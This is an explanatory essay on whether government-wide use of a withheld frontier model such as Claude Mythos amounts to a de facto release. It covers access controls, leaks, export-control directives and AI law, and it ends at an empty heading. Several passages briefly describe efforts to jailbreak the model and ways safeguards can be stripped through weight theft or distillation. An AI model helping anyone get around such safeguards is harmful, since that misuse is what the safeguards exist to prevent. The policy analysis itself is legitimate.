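# When Government-Wide Use of a Withheld AI Model Amounts to Release

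## Withheld models and the argument that internal use releases them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable yet built. In 2026 that usually means a large language model that writes text and computer code and can work on a task for hours without help. Developers sell most of these models to anyone who will pay. A withheld model is a finished model that its developer or a government keeps from general availability because of what it can do. The leading example is Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic first offered in April 2026, and only to a small set of organisations.

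Government agencies want such models too, and in the United States they are under orders to adopt AI quickly. In an agency-wide rollout, an agency gives a withheld model to most of its staff and to the contractors who work beside them. The word "withheld" fits poorly when a whole department uses the model every day, so one can argue that the rollout amounts to a de facto release, meaning a state of access that has the main effects of a public release without the announcement.

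### What a developer holds back

Training a model produces its weights, the many billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. No one can recall copies of the weights once they are made, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer, change it through further training, and pass the copy on.

Most users have hosted access, which means they never receive the weights. They send requests over a network to a model running on a server that someone else controls, and the model's answers are sent back. Whoever runs the server can record a request, refuse it, or close the user's account. US public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's checks have hosted access to the current version, Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), they have had it since 30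 November through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that is meant for government work and operated by US citizens.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train some into the model, so that it declines certain requests, and place others around it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced two products in June, describes safeguards placed around a model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flags a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. On average, the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying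 model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic reserved it for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

From June 2026 the public could use the model behind Mythos 5, and Anthropic withheld only the version without some of its filters. These filters are classifiers that run separately from the model, so a thief who copied the weights would not have to run them. For testing, developers also keep "helpful only" versions with no safeguards.

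Safeguards are also imperfect where they are in place. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. For models generally, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

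### Why anyone would withhold a model

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview, the first version, because of the risk of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it could independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders can use that ability to repair software, but attackers can use it to break in. The company therefore offered the model to partners that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic stated that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities.

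The worry is largely about how much one person can do with such a tool. At Booz Allen, a large government contractor that took part in the early programme, a single analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days, work that the firm says would normally have taken a larger team several months. An intruder with the model would save the same labour. In *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg story published in the Miami Herald, one person familiar with the discussions among defence officials compared giving a hacker the model to turning a conventional soldier into a special forces operator.

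Theft is a second reason. An attacker can steal a model's weights, or use distillation to transfer its abilities to another model without copying the weights. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distil its models to train competitors in authoritarian countries. A competing model built this way may have no safeguards.

Military advantage may be a third motive for a state to withhold a model, because a tool for finding flaws in an adversary's systems is worth most while the adversary lacks it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set policy for AI in national security in June, aims at a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". But that passage is about adopting AI faster, and the published text contains no instruction to keep a model from the public. The memorandum is therefore poor evidence that the US government has withheld a model for military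 advantage.

### Clearance and need-to-know

Governments have long relied on two rules to keep things from the public while large numbers of officials use them. The first requires a clearance, which is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The second, need-to-know, limits cleared people to what their work requires, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file.

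Both rules were developed for documents and are hard to apply to a model. A security officer can keep the file on one country from an analyst who covers another, but a person with permission to ask a model about one subject can usually try another unless a filter prevents it. A commercial model also does not become classified just because an agency uses it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for a voluntary arrangement for the most capable commercial models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model with advanced cyber capabilities as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" (organisations selected for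 early access) receive it.

### The argument that a rollout is a release

The case for treating an agency-wide rollout as a release has four premises.

1. Release is a matter of effects. If outsiders can do what a public release would let them do, the model is out, whatever anyone has or has not announced.
2. Orders to adopt AI, together with the place of contractors in government work, would give a withheld model a very large user base.
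3. User bases of that size leak.
4. What leaks gives outsiders much of what a release would have given them.

If all four hold, an agency-wide rollout of a withheld model is a release in practice.

One reason to judge release by its effects is that the terminology settles very little. The executive order of 2 June uses "release" for handing a model to trusted partners. When Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote to Cabinet departments about Mythos in April, he spoke of "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". In its system card, Anthropic declined to "release" Mythos Preview for general availability and four pages later decided to "release" it to a small number of partners. "Deploy" is also used loosely. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examined how people use the term and found that in most cases it could be read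 more broadly than public or commercial release. Whether withholding a model still achieves anything therefore has to be judged by who can use it and whether anyone can stop them.

The premise about numbers rests on the orders. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to work with industry so that the leading frontier models become "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", and gives the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can adopt new models quickly. The June executive order directs the Department of Homeland Security to ease access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks. A critic could object that the purchasing clause refers to closing the gap between what the public has and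 what the national security workforce has. This suggests that it was meant for officials stuck with worse tools than they could buy at home, so it may not be an order to give everyone a model that the public cannot get.

Larger groups are more likely to leak, partly because of arithmetic. If each of *n* users has a small chance *p* of leaking in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in 100,000, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a leak in a year would be about 1% with 1,000 users and above 99% with 500,000. Real users are not independent and nobody knows the true value of *p*, but the way the risk grows with the number of users explains why people who make this argument care so much about headcount. They can also point to actual leaks, above all those by Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who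 gave classified files to journalists in 2013, and Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents in an online chat group a decade later.

Snowden and Teixeira leaked documents, though, and the argument needs its last premise to extend the comparison to models. Unlike a photograph of a secret report, which captures the report itself, a photograph of a model's answer captures only that answer. To give outsiders "much of" what a release would give, a user with hosted access would have to lend out a login, pass on working attack code, or collect outputs in bulk for distillation. If those methods turn out to give outsiders much less than a release would, the conclusion would fail even with an enormous number of users.

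### The case that it is not

Defenders of internal use can accept that people leak but argue that it matters little. In their view, a withheld model in an agency differs from a public one because its users are vetted, their activity is logged, the operator can revoke their access, and the weights stay where they are.

To join Anthropic's verification programme, an organisation submits its details and those of the person applying, describes its security work and attests to a set of security controls, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. The organisation's administrators then decide which employees get seats, so the customer does part of the vetting. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, to detect attacks that spread across many requests.

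Access to AI models has already been revoked, which nobody could have done with a file that Snowden had copied. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic announced it would disable both for all customers. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 later that month, amid Anthropic's supply-chain dispute with the government.

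Withholding a model also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool, and this head start need not be long. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic began selling a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Some of the organisations in the early programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. A rollout that leaks slowly and only a little might preserve nearly all of that benefit.

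This answer is incomplete for two reasons. First, NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Access could still be revoked, but the decision would rest with the government that ordered the rollout. Second, most of the listed protections apply to hosted access in general. Fable 5 was on public sale, yet its weights stayed on servers, and Anthropic logged its use and could switch it off. Compared with that kind of public release, an agency-wide rollout has the clear advantage of vetted users, but a clear disadvantage if those users get the version with the safeguards lifted. It differs far more from a release of the weights themselves.

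### What depends on the answer

Legal duties are the first thing to change with the definition of internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as use exclusively within the organisation that developed the system, and counts access for customers as external. Under that definition, an agency that rents a company's model is an external customer, even though the public has no access. If "internal" instead covers any organisation that holds a model and does not offer it to the public, an agency running its own copy is using it internally. The difference matters in Europe, where developers owe a detailed report on each general-purpose model they place on the market, while the main document for internal systems is a high-level safety framework. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in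 the AI Act* (2025). Regulators may also want to know about internal use in its own right. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) link their proposed disclosures to the periodic reports that developers must make under new laws in California and New York and under the EU's code of practice.

The argument also affects how a government should spend its money. In NSPM-11, the White House directs agencies to help willing companies vet personnel and secure data centres physically and against cyberattacks. Such measures protect the weights where they are stored, which is very useful if an adversary needs the weights. They would do little to stop an official from copying answers off a screen. If a rollout gives away most of a model's value through its users, a government would do better to spend on repairing its software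 beforehand, or to give the model to fewer people.

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 120 while preparing an action that would let federal agencies use the same model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. An unnamed official cited the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without degrading the government's own access. A shortage of computing power would justify the refusal whether or not the model had leaked. The misuse argument is weaker because it assumes that attackers cannot already get access to Mythos from inside the agencies.

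## What counts as releasing a model

The argument that an agency-wide rollout amounts to a release assumes that release is defined by its effects, so a model counts as released if outsiders can do what a public release would let them do. Testing that assumption requires a definition of release. Researchers mostly treat release as a matter of degree. Legislators and officials need a threshold that a court can apply, and they have set different ones, so the same rollout can count as a release under one definition but not another.

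### Release as a scale

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, rather than the two often used in debates, open and closed. It bases them on a review of how developers handled generative systems from 2018 to 2022. No one outside the developer can use a fully closed system, and sometimes most people inside can't either. In a staged release, the developer puts the system out gradually while studying the risks. Hosted access gives people only a simple interface, while access through an API (application programming interface) also lets their own software send requests to the model. A downloadable model comes with its weights, and a fully open one also comes with everything else, including the training data. More open systems are easier for outsiders to examine, but their risks are harder for the developer to control.

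A model can move along this scale before its developer intends it to. In 2022, Stability AI first offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days. The leak was clearly a de facto release, because it gave outsiders the model itself regardless of the company's timetable.

Solaiman treats gating, which limits access to approved people, as a separate choice that applies to both hosted and downloadable models. Gating is easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can revoke an account. It is unreliable for downloads, because people who hold the weights can send them to others. In either case, the developer can't fully monitor whether approved users show others their screens or lend out their logins. Solaiman still regards gating as a useful barrier. A withheld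 model in an agency is gated, so its place among the six levels doesn't show how many people are allowed to use it, which is what matters most to the argument.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) later argued that release describes only what a developer makes available, while access describes whether people can use it in practice. Access depends on hardware, money, the technical skill the system requires, and how well it suits the user's purpose. For example, anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but in early 2025 running it required at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total, excluding servers. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, but a good chat interface can allow people with no technical background, including malicious ones, to use a closed model like that.

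An agency-wide rollout is largely an increase in access in this sense. The agency pays for the computing and gives each employee access to the model, while the developer makes nothing new available to the public. If a model's effects depend on who can use it in practice, the premise is correct in not relying on announcements. But the same distinction can also count against calling a leak a release. Users of a public product don't need their own hardware, whereas a stolen copy of a large model is useless to someone who cannot afford to run it. A foreign intelligence service can easily find $200,000, so the expense is an obstacle only to poorer thieves.

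### The model as a tool and as a file

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains why hosted access differs from handing a model over. A trained model is a file that people can inspect, copy and share. It is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it in certain ways without giving them the file.

Giving others access to a model safely requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, and the developer can build them into the model or into procedures such as vetting. Controls on modification and reproduction stop a user from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building another one. Without this second set, the use controls are ineffective, because a user with the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer prohibited.

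Publishing a model with a part missing does little to control how people use it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. People either could not use the chatbot or found substitute code online and had full use of it.

The distinction between tool and file is a good reason to resist the simplest form of the premise about effects. With hosted access, a hundred thousand officials can use a model without any of them having a copy of it. But they keep its answers, and an answer containing working attack code is itself a file that someone can pass on.

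Shevlane's account also assumes that someone other than the user controls access to the weights. This is usually the developer, although Shevlane allows that developers could hand decisions about access to others or that governments could regulate them. If an agency runs the model on its own machines, its analysts can still only use the model, but the agency has the weights and the developer has lost the controls that hosted access gave it.

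### Inside and outside the developer

Much of this literature contrasts release with internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as narrowly as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* does, so giving even one government analyst a login makes the deployment external. The definition is clear, but it puts access for 50 analysts in the same category as access for the whole public.

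The primer's reasons for worrying about internal deployment fit an agency better than its definition of the term does. Apollo Research expects that companies may run systems internally with weaker safeguards than their customers get, give some staff privileged access, and use the systems for their most valuable work. It notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before offering it to anyone else, and first showed Voice Engine to the public more than a year after completing it. An agency may also use a withheld model for important work, with weaker safeguards, for months or years before the public sees anything comparable. However, the primer does not cover rogue employees or thieves, so it offers little help with the question of leaks.

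American regulators control some other dangerous products before they reach a market. Anyone who wants to possess or use certain pathogens and toxins, including a government agency, must first register with the Department of Health and Human Services and submit a security plan. Possession alone triggers this duty, whether or not a laboratory has "released" the pathogen. A manufacturer that wants to test a new chemical with a few customers must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum number of people who may receive it and the maximum number who may be exposed. American AI law is less precise than the rules in these fields, which treat limited use as a separate stage and quantify it.

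### What "deploy" means in California

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them. In April 2025, Apollo Research recommended that companies extend these frameworks to internal deployment by testing models before internal use and setting tiers of access that might depend on a security clearance.

California has since made part of this compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, is far above the revenue threshold. Developers that meet both thresholds must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review risks when they decide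 to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

The Act does not define "extensively". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the word could refer to how long people use a system, how much they use it or how far they rely on it, and that New York's RAISE Act has the same gap. A system can also pass from experiment to daily reliance with no single moment of deployment, which adds to the difficulty. Agency rollouts can grow in the same way, from a pilot to a division and then to the whole department.

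The text defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party", whether that party will run the model, alter it, copy it or build it into other programs. It sets no minimum number of users and does not mention the public, so a developer that supplies a new model to one federal agency appears to deploy it. The developer would then have to publish a transparency report on its website by the day it deploys the model, although it may redact the report to protect national security.

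Two of the Act's exceptions matter for government use. Making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it is not deployment. That exception could cover an agency that spends a month testing a model, but not one whose staff write code with it every day. The Act also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion probably does not cover leaks, because an employee who steals access is not acting lawfully, but the wording is open to dispute.

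Other American texts define deployment differently. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, defines it as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". That plainly covers weights on an agency's servers, but it is harder to apply to hosted access, because the model stays in the developer's custody while its users are outside it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader because it defined deploying a high-risk system as using it.

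### Placing on the market and putting into service in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate terms for selling a system and using it. "Placing on the market" is the "first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" in the Union. Apollo Research interprets "for own use" to include a developer's internal use, but whether the Act covers such use is still debated.

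*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that the Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the market, and that its clause on models does not mention putting them into service. However, one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, provides that when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". On this reading, a company could place a model on the market without offering it to any customer, which is far from the ordinary meaning of "release".

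Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that public or private bodies place on the market, put into service or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that a European defence ministry uses only for defence is therefore outside the Act, whether it has 50 users or a million. The exclusion covers only those purposes, so a company that sells the same system to banks must still meet the Act's ordinary duties for those sales.

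### "Release" in the executive order of 2 June

Under the voluntary arrangement in the White House order, the government gets "access" to a covered frontier model before the developer plans to "release such models to other trusted partners". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide to the order, interprets the release to partners as a narrower one that comes before any broad public release.

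The drafters thus use "release" for a step that leaves the public out, and a weaker word, "access", for what the government gets. In their vocabulary, a rollout across federal agencies is access, while giving the same model to a few dozen companies is a release. The word "other" blurs this distinction slightly, because it implies that the government is itself one of the trusted partners. A later clause lists the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, which also suggests that release and publication are different acts.

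Nothing in the order makes the number of users inside the government relevant. This may be deliberate, since the order is meant to get models to defenders early. It also means the order cannot be used to determine whether a rollout has the effects of a release.

### The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June

Export law defines release more exactly than any of these, and ten days after the order the US Commerce Department extended that definition. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology and software are "released" through "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals technology or source code, or through "oral or written exchanges" of either. Lending someone a password also counts if it leads to such a release.

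Releasing technology or source code "(but not object code)" to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a machine runs. A foreign engineer in California can therefore run a controlled program without a deemed export, as long as the engineer does not see its source code or the technology behind it.

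Under this definition, the recipient's nationality matters but the number of recipients does not. A transfer between two people in the United States is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. An agency could therefore give a model, including its weights, to a million American staff in the United States without releasing it in the sense of export law.

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the letter forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, under threat of civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official explained that another company claimed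 to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that certain dealings need a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

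The legal theory has four steps. First, export law covers the model itself. Second, giving someone remote access to the model releases it. Third, if that person is a foreign national in the United States, the release is a deemed export. Fourth, the export needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that the model will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

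Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found problems with most of this. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. By statute, technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter names no such item. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person. The firm did accept that the finding of a risk had a factual basis in the public record, given what the models can reportedly do.

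Remote access is the most doubtful step. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that recent regulations suggest that permitting access to Fable does not release it, except in the case of Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

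The best defence of the theory is that these models matter because of what they can do for a user. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that, on the government's logic, giving someone access to an AI capability resembles giving them controlled technical knowledge. A spy who can ask a model for working attack code may have no interest in the weights. Treating access this way is reasonable policy but a weak reading of a rule about inspecting source code, and the pending bill is the more natural way to achieve the same result.

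Anthropic could not tell foreign users of its public product from American ones. Commerce had not required it to cut off Americans, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said in Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* that officials must have known a total shutdown was the company's only option. Two weeks later, Lutnick sent another letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes it as lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", and it did the same for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department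 terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), the department ended the whole directive on 30 June.

The theory has not been fully tested. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's authority. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute prescribes for identifying emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

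For eighteen days, the US government held that a person who uses a model has received it. This is the strongest official support for the view that release is defined by its effects. But it gives the argument about agency rollouts only limited support, because the theory depends on the user's nationality. A contractor with one foreign engineer would need a licence, while a department staffed entirely by American citizens would not. The letter of 26 June then changed the criterion again, from the user's nationality to whether their employer was on a list.

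### Five questions

These definitions conflict because each uses only one feature of access. A more useful test assesses each feature separately. Five questions cover most of what the researchers and the laws address.

1. *Who can use the model?* The answer includes how many people there are, who vetted them and whether any are foreign nationals.
2. *Can anyone withdraw access?* It matters who holds that power, and whether they could use it without stopping important work.
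3. *Does anyone observe the use?* A log that nobody examines counts for less than one that somebody checks for misuse.
4. *Can anyone copy the weights?* Ordinary users and the administrators of the server may be in very different positions.
5. *Are the safeguards on?* A user who gets the model without its filters can do more harm per request.

If someone copies the weights, the answers to the other questions change for them and for everyone they share the copy with. They can run the model where nobody can withdraw it or observe its use, and they can retrain it to remove safeguards. No other answer has this effect, which is why Solaiman and Shevlane both treat handing over the weights as the step that is hardest to control.

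### Five cases

The table applies the questions to five imaginary arrangements. The assumptions are that the partner companies and the defence platform have hosted access, and that the isolated network has no outside connection, so it must hold a copy of the weights.

| Arrangement | Who can use it? | Can anyone withdraw access? | Does anyone observe the use? | Can anyone copy the weights? | Are the safeguards on? |
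|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 analysts on an isolated network | 50 cleared staff | The agency can; the developer cannot | Only the agency | Administrators, if they can get a copy off the network | The agency decides |
| 40 partner companies | Employees whom the companies choose | The developer can, at once | The developer | Not the users | Partly lifted for security work |
| Million-user defence platform | About a million staff and contractors | The operator can close any account; closing all of them would halt work | The operator, mostly by automated checks | Not the users | Depends on the version |
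| Weights in a government data centre | Anyone the agency admits | The agency can; the developer cannot | Only the agency | Administrators | The agency decides |
| Public chatbot with identity checks | Anyone who passes the check | The developer can, at once | The developer | Not the users | Yes |

The public chatbot is the only arrangement that everyone would call a release. But it is as closed as any of the others on every question except the first, and the most closed on safeguards. If its identity checks record nationality, they would let the developer do what Anthropic could not do in June.

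On an isolated network, a copy of the weights is outside the developer's control, and the developer can neither see what happens to it nor switch it off. Most people would still say that the model has barely been released, since this arrangement has by far the fewest users. If one administrator stole that copy, the result would be worse than anything a single chatbot user could cause. Isolation makes such a theft much harder, as does the small number of people who could attempt it.

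The data centre is like the isolated network but with less protection. It can serve many more people, and its machines may be connected to others. If nothing else differs, the data centre is closer to a release on some questions and at least as close on the rest, so the comparison is easy.

The developer can withdraw the 40 companies' access, observe their use and keep control of the weights. The weaknesses are that the companies get the model with some safeguards lifted and that the developer relies on each company to choose its users sensibly. Until the developer noticed, a thief with one of the companies' logins could do more per request than a thief with a chatbot account.

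The most important question about the million-user platform is whether its filters are on. If they are, the platform is much like the public chatbot, except that its users have had some vetting and it would be harder for the operator to shut down. If they are off, a million people have the version that the developer judged unfit for the public, and an outsider with just one of their logins could do what a public product's filters are meant to prevent.

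The laws classify these cases differently. Under California law all five look like deployment, because in each the developer makes the model available to a third party for use. Under the older BIS opinions none is a release, as long as no foreign person gets access to the source code or the technology. The theory of 12 June would cover the chatbot if it had foreign users, and any partner company or defence contractor with foreign staff, but not 50 American analysts. The EU's AI Act covers the chatbot if the developer offers it in Europe, but excludes systems used exclusively for defence, however many people use them.

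### A matter of degree on several dimensions

Scoring each arrangement would not settle which is more of a release, because the ranking depends on weights that nobody has a principled way to choose. Suppose each question earns 0 for the most closed answer and 2 for the most open. The public chatbot gets 2 for its users and 0 for everything else, for a total of 2. The isolated network gets 0 for its users, 1 each for withdrawal, observation and model weights, and 2 for safeguards if the agency has turned them off, for a total of 5. By this count, giving 50 analysts access in a sealed room is more of a release than giving the whole public a chatbot. If the first question, about users, counts four times as much as the others, the chatbot gets 8 and the network still gets 5. These scores are invented, but any others would have the same problem.

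Without such weights, one arrangement is clearly closer to a full release than another only if it is at least as open on all five questions and more open on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked. The data centre and the isolated network can be ranked this way, but the chatbot cannot be ranked against either the isolated network or an unfiltered defence platform.

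For most purposes, how an adversary gets access to a model matters a great deal. A defender of the argument about rollouts might object that a model is released once an adversary can use it by any route. That is fair for an adversary who needs the model only once, for instance to find a way into one system. But an adversary with a borrowed login has to work under observation and loses the model when someone closes the account, while one with a copy of the weights has it permanently. Both are effects of a release, but public hosted access has only ever given people temporary, observed use.

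The premise about effects therefore holds only in a narrower form. Access can have the effects of a release without an announcement, as the leak of Stable Diffusion showed. But a public release of weights lets outsiders do very different things from a public release of a filtered chatbot, so anyone who calls a rollout a release has to say which kind they mean. If they mean a hosted product, a million unfiltered accounts with poor monitoring could come close to it, or in some respects go beyond it. If they mean published weights, the number of accounts matters much less than the number of people who can reach the server that holds the weights.

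## Adoption mandates and the spread of withheld models through US agencies

A large workforce matters to the argument only if its members would get access to a withheld model. Supporters cite the orders US agencies have received since 2025 to adopt AI quickly, but most of those orders concern models that anyone can buy. Claude Mythos, the withheld model whose spread through the government is best documented, reached selected teams in a few agencies, and some officials complained that the White House was keeping it from them.

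### What the orders require

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, has the broadest wording. It recommends requiring agencies to give frontier language models, and training in their use, to every employee whose work could benefit, as far as practicable. The plan does not distinguish between models on sale and withheld ones, and had little reason to, since Anthropic did not withhold Mythos until almost nine months later. Taken literally, the recommendation covers both. But an agency cannot hand out a model that the developer refuses to supply, and the recommendation is not binding until an official turns it into an order. The plan is just as general about the military, stating that the country "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

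The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, had issued two binding memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21, on the use of AI, requires agencies to remove obstacles to adoption, the larger ones to publish a strategy, and all of them to test AI before relying on it for decisions with serious effects on people. M-25-22, on purchasing, requires contracts to protect agencies against being locked into one supplier and bars suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent.

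Neither memorandum sets a target number of users. Both exclude national security systems, the computer systems that support intelligence and military operations. Demand for a model that is good at breaking into software would be highest there. In NSPM-11, the White House gave officials 90 days to write a separate policy for those systems, keeping it as close to M-25-21 as they found appropriate.

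The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, largely removed price as a possible obstacle to adoption. Through its OneGov programme, it negotiates with suppliers on behalf of all agencies at once. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply their chatbots for $1, and Google asked 47 cents per agency. At those prices a manager saves almost nothing by limiting accounts. The deals covered business and government editions of products already on the market.

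The Pentagon's rule is the strictest about speed. In an AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the department to be able to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This deadline doesn't apply to a model that its developer never releases publicly. The rule therefore encourages very large rollouts only of models that outsiders can already get.

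NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is the order most likely to apply to a withheld model. Its policy section calls for "the most advanced frontier models" to become broadly available to national security professionals, and it does not require that the public have them first. When he signed it, the most advanced models included Mythos. The purchasing clause aims only to catch up with what the public has, but it names responsible officials and sets a deadline, while the policy section only states an aim. The purchasing clause is therefore the better guide to what agencies must do, though the policy section leaves them room to try for more. Even the policy section tells agencies to speed up adoption by identifying "mission areas" where AI would help, which sounds more like selecting uses than giving everyone a login.

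Other provisions would help a model spread once one agency had it. An agency that customises a commercial model or builds its own must share the result across the national security enterprise where possible. The memorandum defines that enterprise as the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. Senior officials also had 120 days, until early October, to start joint "data and model exchanges" accessible from several enclaves (separately protected networks). The memorandum does not specify what an exchange contains. It could be a catalogue of services that each network hosts for itself, or a store from which administrators copy weights. A store would be a much larger step, because each copy would give more administrators a chance to take the model.

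These documents all bind agencies, but none obliges a developer to supply a model it has withheld. NSPM-11 refers to partnerships with industry, and the executive order of 2 June makes early government access voluntary. The government can still apply pressure, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include making the best models broadly available. An official could use that clause to threaten a company that holds back its strongest model. This would be an aggressive interpretation, since the memorandum's complaints about industry concern dependence on single vendors and the risk that a company might disable a system in use. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren had a different worry and demanded hearings on whether the rush was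 leaving Americans exposed.

### How quickly GenAI.mil grew

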